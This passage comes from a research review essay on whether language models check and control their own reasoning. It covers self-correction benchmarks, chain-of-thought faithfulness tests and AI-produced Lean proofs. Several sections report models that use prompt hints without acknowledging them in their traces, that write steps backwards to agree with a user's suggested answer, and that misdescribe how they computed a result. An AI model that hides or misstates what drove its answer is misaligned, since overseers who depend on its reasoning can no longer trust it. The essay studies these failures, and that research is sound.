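Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains between 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

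An important limitation is that every question comes with an error, so the benchmark measures how many wrong answers "Wait" corrects but not how many right answers it would make wrong.

### How earlier errors affect later steps

An error that stays in the text can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

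The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Even very large non-reasoning models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect after a correct history, did worse after a faulty one. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text consistently with what came before, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. A calculation that assumes the same chance of error at every step of a long task can therefore be too optimistic.

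Qwen3's reasoning models didn't show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the researchers scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total got full credit. The models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning traces. They avoided being misled by old errors, but they didn't have to find or fix any.

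Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at each turn, but the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Removing older turns from the context worked better for a non-reasoning model. That fix suits a running total because only the latest figure matters, but the harness, rather than the model, selects what to remove.

### Prompts that tell a model how to check

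If models don't check their work by themselves, a prompt could give them a procedure for checking it. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) bases one on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. The prompt tells the model to plan its approach, monitor its steps and evaluate the result. The paper compares this prompt with asking for an answer directly and with asking the model to think step by step. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CorrectBench, which tests finding and correcting errors.

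| Model and test | Direct | Step by step | Plan, monitor, evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 80.7% | 78.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, CorrectBench | 52.9% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 91.7% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, CorrectBench | 79.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% |

The procedure lowered the GSM8K score of Llama, which isn't a reasoning model, by 11 points, much as written guidance hurt the weakest models in Li and colleagues' experiment. It didn't lower the score of Qwen, which is a reasoning model. Both models did better on CorrectBench with the procedure than with a direct prompt, but a "step by step" prompt helped Qwen as much and Llama more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from writing out the reasoning.

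Elenjical and colleagues also report a threefold increase in successful self-correction. People who read Qwen's traces found that it recovered from 12 of 24 errors with the procedure, compared with 7 of 43 with the other prompts. But only 12 of those 43 errors came from the step-by-step prompt, and Qwen recovered from 3 of those 12. These numbers are too small to show that the procedure works better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

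In another test, the model decided whether each question needed the procedure or a quick answer. Llama's score on CorrectBench fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because it gave quick answers to many difficult questions.

### What newer models do

Tests from 2026 are more encouraging than those from 2023, especially where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their answers without outside feedback. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. After review, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

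On Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers are hard to check, Haiku's gain on the multiple-choice questions looks more like guessing again than correction. Its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% even though it changed 77% of its right answers, and only because it had so few right answers to lose. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare reviews with an equal number of independent attempts, so some of the other gains may come from the extra try.

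*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on problems closer to real engineering. Each model had to choose the best of several designs for a system that runs language models, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. In half of the problems, the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design. In the other half, it distorted the predictions but the recommendation was still right, so a model that always trusted the simulator would get exactly half right.

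After each choice, the researchers asked the model to review it and name any flaw that mattered, without saying whether the choice was right. In 174 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and made 10 correct ones wrong, a gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a gain of 1 point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made much better choices before review. Reviewing helped them mainly by restoring good recommendations they had wrongly rejected.

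About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design, since the model also had to work out whether the flaw changed the ranking. Similarly, a student who finds a rounding error still has to decide whether it affects her conclusion.

Models could open files during the reviews that they had skipped earlier, so the reviews did not test self-correction alone. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in only 4% of its first turns but in 80% of its conversations overall. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from reading new material rather than from reconsidering what it already knew.

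*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied revision within a single trace by giving 11 models 400 rebuses, puzzles in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. In the traces where first and final answers could be compared, every model's final answers were more accurate. Qwen 3.8 Max's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones.

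But many revisions failed after the model had noticed a problem. Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the traces that mentioned a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Doubao 2.1 Pro reached a better combination of answer and evidence 1,084 times and then dropped it 653 times. (Other models helped to label the traces, so these counts are approximate.)

Guo and colleagues then removed the reasoning that came before a model noticed a conflict, but kept the puzzle and a description of the conflict. In 44 cases where Qwen 3.8 Max's current answer was wrong, removing the reasoning lowered the rate at which it kept that answer from 47.7% to 9.1%, but raised the number of cases where it reached the right answer only from 5 to 7.

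### A missing trigger or a missing ability

A missing trigger is a good explanation for why the models in Self-Correction Bench failed to correct errors in their own output. They could fix an identical error in the user's text, so they had the knowledge they needed, and one word was often enough to make them use it.

A model's own errors are harder for it to catch. It wrote the faulty line because that line seemed likely, and the line may seem just as likely on a second reading. This may be why the most accurate models in MetaLoop routinely approved their own mistakes. When Tsui showed small models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8%, so at least that share was within their ability to correct. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, or failed to notice those errors even when they were attributed to a user.

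*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) finds that four open models had trouble both detecting and correcting their own errors. It attributes most of the failure to not detecting errors during the reasoning. Inserting statements of low confidence did steer the models away from wrong paths. But even when they had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

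An internal signal that a model has made an error doesn't guarantee that the error can be corrected, either. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that predicted whether a trace was correct with an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). The researchers tried four ways to use the probe's signal, including picking the best of several traces, and all four failed. One possible reason is that the probe mostly detects hard questions, which wouldn't help to choose between traces for the same question.

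Adding the cue "wait" only after wrong answers may also give the model a hint, because people tend to write it after noticing a mistake. A fairer test would add it after both right and wrong answers and measure both *r* and *h*. Suppose a model with 70% accuracy then fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. Its accuracy rises by 4.6 percentage points, which suggests that it could tell right answers from wrong ones and only needed the cue to check them. If it instead spoils 20% of its right answers, its accuracy falls by 8 points, and the cue has only made it change its answers more often.

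Even if a cue passed this test, whoever added it, rather than the model, would have decided to check. Reasoning models write "wait" themselves, and Tsui's training experiment suggests that they can learn to do so from examples. To have strategic control, they would also need to write it where there is good reason for doubt, and keep the better answer when they find one.

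## Whether written reasoning governs the answer

A model that writes "wait, let me check that" may be reconsidering its answer, or it may only be producing the kind of text that usually comes before an answer. Much of the evidence about strategic control comes from written reasoning, so it matters whether that reasoning influences the answer that follows.

### Controlled deliberation

Reasoning is controlled deliberation if it meets two conditions. First, the answer depends on the reasoning steps, so different steps could have led to a different answer. Second, the model chose the steps because they serve the goal, not just because such steps usually come next in similar text.

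A student who copies her neighbour's answer and then invents some working fails the first condition, because her answer didn't come from her working. A student who integrates by parts whatever the integral looks like meets that condition, since her answer follows from her steps, but she fails the second because the problem had no influence on which steps she took. A model might fail both by settling on an answer immediately and then filling a page with stock phrases. The page could still read well, since traces can be coherent even when they are wrong.

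Most experiments test only the first condition. Researchers usually call them tests of faithfulness, or whether the trace accurately represents the process that produced the answer.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often contrast fast thinking, which is automatic and takes little effort, with slow thinking, which is deliberate and relies on working memory. In the bat-and-ball problem, fast thinking produces the answer "10 cents", and most people need slow thinking to see that it is wrong. A model's immediate answers seem similar to fast thinking and its reasoning traces to slow thinking, but the comparison may be misleading.

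A model computes every token in a reasoning trace by the same process, including words like "wait", so a long trace could be a series of automatic steps. An immediate answer can also involve more than one step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found activations for Texas that contributed to the answer, alongside a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas activations with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that its answer depended on a step it hadn't written down.

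### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed a model's reasoning traces in several ways to see whether its answers changed. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut a model's reasoning trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the trace second most, after algebra, but the trace raised accuracy on them by only about one percentage point.

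In another test, they inserted an error into the model's written reasoning and let it continue. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, which makes the correct answer 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%. It had clearly used the faulty line, even though the question still gave the correct figure.

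The third test replaced the trace with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to process before answering but no written steps. Accuracy didn't improve. Newer models, however, can benefit somewhat from filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a December 2025 forum post, reports that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without a trace.

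An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If a model gets the right answer despite an error inserted in its reasoning trace, it may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases by taking questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupting one step of the trace and having the model continue from there.

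| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Inserted errors led to wrong answers more often when the questions were harder for the model. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to difficulty and very little to the type of error. But the type of error seems to matter quite a lot on at least some tasks. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, compared with at most 24.2% for misleading statements.

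The attempt to separate ignored errors from corrected ones was less successful. Another model sorted the cases, and it classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the answers that stayed right as cases of ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. The distinction matters for strategic control because a model with perfect monitoring would correct every inserted error. Its answers would then change no more often than those of a model that ignored its trace completely, so this test can make better control look like less dependence on the trace.

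Removing single steps has a similar problem. Suppose a trace reads "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17". Deleting the first calculation leaves the 12 in the second, so the answer stays the same even if the model needed both calculations to reach it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore distinguishes tests of the whole trace from tests of individual steps.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning traces of 16 models. On grade-school mathematics, removing a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 4.8% of the time. They describe Claude's reasoning as decorative, though the problems were easy for Claude and its reasoning steps may have overlapped.

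Basu and Chakraborty also report that Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the same kind of problem fell from 96% with a trace to 2% without one. The 2% figure is suspicious because Kimi also scored only 3% without a trace when classifying reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to return usable answers. They tried several answer formats to rule this out, but the scores remained far below chance.

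### Hints that models don't mention

Another kind of test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and looks at cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. The usual measure is

acknowledgement rate = P(trace acknowledges the hint | hint changed the answer).

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biased prompts could sway models whose traces never mentioned the bias. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) then tested reasoning models with six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

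Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%). These rates depend partly on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

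In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of traces referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers users would see. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a model can refer to a hint without admitting to using it, for example by mentioning the professor's opinion and then claiming to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Hint tests show that traces leave out causes of the answer, but not that the steps in the trace had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, which is reasonable because any explanation leaves something out. For example, the hint could have changed which option the model examined first, while the written steps determined whether it accepted that option.

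Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the model wrote its steps to fit an answer it had been given. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model can't easily calculate that cosine. Its activations showed that it worked backwards from 4, dividing by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model produced steps that led to those instead. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the researchers suggested.

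This case also shows why the second condition for controlled deliberation refers to *the* goal. The model chose its steps to serve a goal, but that goal was to agree with the user.

### Answers that settle early

More recent studies examine when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning traces in three ways. They trained a probe on the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another model read the trace so far. If the first two methods succeed before the third, the model probably has an answer it has not yet written down.

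On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods often predicted correctly from the start. In one response about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident in an answer before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, predictions from all three methods improved gradually as the trace went on. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS.

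*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) also found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. The remaining steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping once the model had settled shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

Steps that leave the answer unchanged may still be useful, because a check that finds no error does the same. The token savings suggest that much of this checking was unnecessary on the questions tested, but not that it couldn't have caught an error. A better test would introduce a good reason for doubt after the model has settled on an answer and see whether the answer changes.

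Probes can also mislead, because a trace often discusses several candidate answers and a probe may detect the next one the model will mention instead of the one it has chosen. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. Their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. However, on Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces for MMLU, a setup closer to Boppana and colleagues' experiment, a probe identified the final answer much more reliably than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues also got similar results without a probe, by making the model answer immediately, so their main finding probably still holds.

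Boppana and colleagues also found some evidence that reconsideration in traces is real. On a question about Python 3, R1's trace first favoured the answer for Python 2, then corrected the version. The probe's prediction changed at around the same time. In the MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, backtracking and similar moments occurred in 2.0% of R1's steps, compared with 4.5% in its other MMLU responses. Boppana and colleagues say that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a difference of about two to one. They also found no consistent link between the timing of these moments and that of changes in the probe's confidence.

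### Training on irrelevant traces

The most striking evidence against taking traces literally comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote a record of a search in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm. A program could check every line of this record, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

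Some models learned from correct records. Others learned from the same mazes and solutions, but each record came from an unrelated maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path through three types of maze after training on the first type.

| Training | Same type as training | More winding mazes | Open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
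| Swapped records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, but they did about as well as the others. Further training with verifiable rewards raised their score on the first type of maze to 99.5%, though they still wrote no valid records. In a second set of models, trained on correct records, the same kind of training improved the answers but made the records less accurate. These results are evidence against the assumption that rewarding right answers also teaches sound reasoning.

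Writing a trace therefore helped these models even when its apparent meaning was irrelevant to the maze. The extra tokens may have allowed useful calculations, or may have carried information in a form that the checker couldn't recognise. But the experiment compares models with different training, so although it shows that a model can learn to do without a meaningful trace, it doesn't show that a model trained on meaningful traces ignores them.

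### Problems that need written steps

Some problems are too long to solve without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the trace more as a scratchpad for work that requires memory or planning than as a story about how the model reasoned. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to use a hint such as "the answer is C", so it isn't surprising that models can use such hints without mentioning them.

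The argument relies on the architecture of language models, nearly all of which are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A layer can use what earlier layers computed about previous tokens, but not the results of later layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before the model writes a token. To chain more steps than that, the model has to write down a result and read it back in.

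Suppose a network can do 50 dependent steps per token, and a problem needs 1,000 steps that each use the result of the last. The network needs at least 20 tokens, so it must write down intermediate results at least 19 times before the answer. Filler tokens can't replace those results, because they let the network do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence. This may be why *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler could match a written trace only on certain tasks.

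Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its reasoning trace, however developers train it. When every step of a task depends on other steps, replacing the trace with filler reduces accuracy to chance. On such a task, open-weight reasoning models also fell back to their baseline without their traces, and traces of limited length helped less as the problem grew.

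Experiments on ordinary questions also found that models depend more on their written reasoning when the questions are harder. Lanham and colleagues found this by giving a model harder addition problems, Jia and Mu by inserting errors into the reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues by tracking when the answer settled. Dependence also varies with ability, and a strong model may not need written steps for a question that a weak model can't answer without them. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight question sets, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one.

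Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the competition problems without writing out any reasoning, so the argument applies only to problems that are much harder than those it solved or that need unusually long chains of steps. The argument also establishes only the first condition for controlled deliberation, because a model that copies out the steps of a known algorithm needs every line it writes but hasn't chosen any of them.

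### Explaining a sum afterwards

Models can also misdescribe reasoning they never wrote down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Inside the model, one set of calculations estimated the sum at about 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

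The likely reason is that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but learned to do them through training that rewarded accurate predictions and didn't specify a method, so it could add without having learned to describe how it adds. The mismatch is good evidence that a model's explanations can be wrong about its own processing, but weak evidence about traces, because the explanation came after the answer and couldn't have influenced it. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used it to reach the answer.

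People also misreport their reasons. In a 1970s experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. This suggests that people's explanations are unreliable evidence of how they deliberated, not that they can't deliberate.

### What an unfaithful trace shows about control

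The same caution applies to models. A trace that leaves out a hint or continues long after the answer has settled is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. But the model could still have controlled its reasoning through activity that it never wrote down, as Haiku did when it chose a rhyme before starting the line. R1's response about the "New World Order" is better evidence of a control failure, though a narrow one. If the probe was right, R1 had its answer from the start and failed to stop.

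This weakens Li and colleagues' comparison of people and models, which relies on what models write. The finding that models rarely abstain, even when errors have serious consequences, is unaffected because it concerns what the models did.

A more direct test of controlled deliberation would give a model the same train timetable twice, asking once for the cheapest journey and once for the fastest. If the model selects steps that serve the goal, it should compare fares when looking for the cheapest journey and times when looking for the fastest. Researchers could then change a fare in both traces. If the answers depend on the steps, the change should affect the choice of the cheapest journey, unless the model corrects the error, but not the choice of the fastest.

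## What success on long tasks shows

The strongest argument against the claim that AI lacks strategic control comes from tasks much longer than most of the tests so far. In a task that lasts days, a system has to break a goal into parts, choose which part to attempt next, and notice when an approach is failing. A system that couldn't do this should lose track long before finishing, however good it was at single steps. Yet in 2026, AI systems finished several projects that would take people years.

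Suppose a project has twenty points where there are three plausible ways to continue, and only one of them works. Someone choosing at random would have a one in 3.5 billion chance of getting every choice right. Blind repetition therefore can't explain success on long tasks unless something corrects bad choices along the way. Whether that success shows strategic control depends on what made the corrections.

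### How long a task models can finish

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would have reached nearly seven hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress seems to have been at least that fast.

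A longer horizon doesn't have to mean better control. Suppose a model makes *e* serious mistakes per hour of work, catches and repairs a share *s* of them, and fails if it misses any. If the mistakes are independent,

h = 0.69 / (e × (1 − s)).

A model that makes 0.69 mistakes an hour and catches none has a horizon of one hour. Its horizon would rise to eight hours if it made an eighth as many mistakes, or if it made just as many and caught seven out of eight. Making fewer mistakes takes object-level skill, while catching them takes monitoring and control, so a longer horizon doesn't show which of these improved.

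### Three proofs and who directed them

Mathematics has better records of who decided what. Many of the recent results use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with Claude, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives his timeline as 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and guided the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. Claude then made many of the technical choices. For example, the argument chains together constructions called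 theta lifts, and Claude suggested the chain's length (√X for a sum of length X).

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. It is less clear who dropped the failed ideas. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success comes both from skill in directing AI and from better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much comes from each.

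People did much less in Anthropic's run on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had put a complete proof into Lean. A project at Imperial College London has five years of funding just to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. Dozens of Claude agents completed the whole Lean proof between 7 and 17 August 2026.

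According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher behind the run, occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents stated and proved the 29,511 theorems in the final proof and checked one another's statements. But they followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they didn't have to discover the overall route. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

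The start-up Axiom Math involved people more closely when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom says in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The agents started from a blueprint that Axiom gave them, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the plan had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

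Huxiu also reports that the AI found 34 major logical flaws in the published work. One broke an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Two experts in the field, Lyons and Solomon, helped Axiom prove a new theorem that closed the gap, building on a theory Solomon had published in 1976.

The control in these projects came from people, the model doing a piece of work, other instances of the model, and outside checkers.

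| Source of control | Riemann hypothesis | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Chose which ideas to combine and where to apply them | Stated the goal and commented on priorities; earlier mathematicians supplied the route | Supplied a blueprint, directed the agents and helped repair a gap |
| The model | Made many technical choices | Planned proofs, compared routes and dropped some | Wrote proofs and found flaws in published arguments |
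| Other instances | Unclear | Reviewed statements, found false lemmas and corrected estimates | Dozens worked at once, but it is unclear how much they checked one another |
| Outside checkers | Lean and several independent checkers | Lean and two outside tools | Lean |

In other cases, people did almost nothing to direct the mathematics. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). MindStudio describes how, a few months before Alpöge's proof, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then mostly sent encouragement. Claude didn't prove it, but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

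These cases are strong evidence that models can find an approach that works without a person choosing it. But a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models failed to solve, or how often they persisted with a hopeless approach.

### Decisions the agents made for themselves

The Fermat run is especially informative because Anthropic published excerpts from the agents' reasoning. On the ninth day, an agent was working on a lemma about a group acting on a ring-shaped region. It tried a shortcut that failed, then thought of a "beautiful route" that involved counting zeros on a circle. It checked that this would still work if some zeros were repeated. Then it noticed that the project hadn't yet proved the counting theorem this route required, judged the route "too heavy" and went back to its original plan.

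The agent showed strategic control in its written reasoning. It compared two approaches by what each would require, and an attractive idea distracted it only briefly.

Other agents also prompted changes. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about power series. The second agent confirmed the error and dropped its planned route, but noted that the theorem might still be true. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove it, a different agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

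The agents were much worse at estimating how long things would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. A later step, estimated at "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent had already written the hard part for something else. These errors are the opposite of the overconfidence agents showed during software tasks in Barkan and colleagues' experiments.

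Bad estimates did little harm here because the agents had to prove every step eventually, and dozens of them could work at once. If they had needed to choose between routes on a fixed budget, the same mistake could have led them to abandon the easiest route.

Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they show that agents sometimes changed course for good reasons, but not how often they failed to when they should have. The duplication in the finished proof suggests that they missed many chances to change course. In Claude's later assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

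### Why a checker replaces much self-monitoring

A proof made of 29,511 theorems fails if one essential theorem is wrong. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about 5%. Without a checker, the agents would have needed extremely good monitoring to find the few errors among so many correct results.

With Lean, a wrong proof just costs another attempt. If each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

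1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing a proof. The model doesn't need to identify which attempt worked, because the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. Lean is in effect a confidence signal with perfect calibration and discrimination. Its error messages also help locate faults, and the model can stop once Lean accepts a proof.

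A checker also makes it much easier to correct bad choices. In the project with twenty three-way choices, an agent that got feedback only at the end might have to try billions of combinations. If it could test each choice separately, it would need at most 60 tries.

The Fermat run was closer to the easier case because mathematicians already knew which intermediate theorems led to the goal. In the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an agent could have proved a hundred lemmas that didn't help, and Lean would have accepted them all because it verifies steps and can't evaluate an approach. The Riemann proof is therefore a harder test of strategic control, but it is also the project where a person's judgment about which direction to take seems to have mattered most.

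Lean doesn't help much with false statements either. A false lemma has a *q* of zero, so an agent could make any number of attempts without learning whether the lemma was false or just hard. The Fermat agents therefore usually had others check that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, they found and corrected a false statement, and less than three hours later they had finished the whole branch that depended on it.

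A checker also cannot guarantee that a formal statement means what people think it means. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without errors.

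Nobody could have reached the same confidence by reading the proof. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline seemed insane and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Mathematicians are still working out how the proof works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

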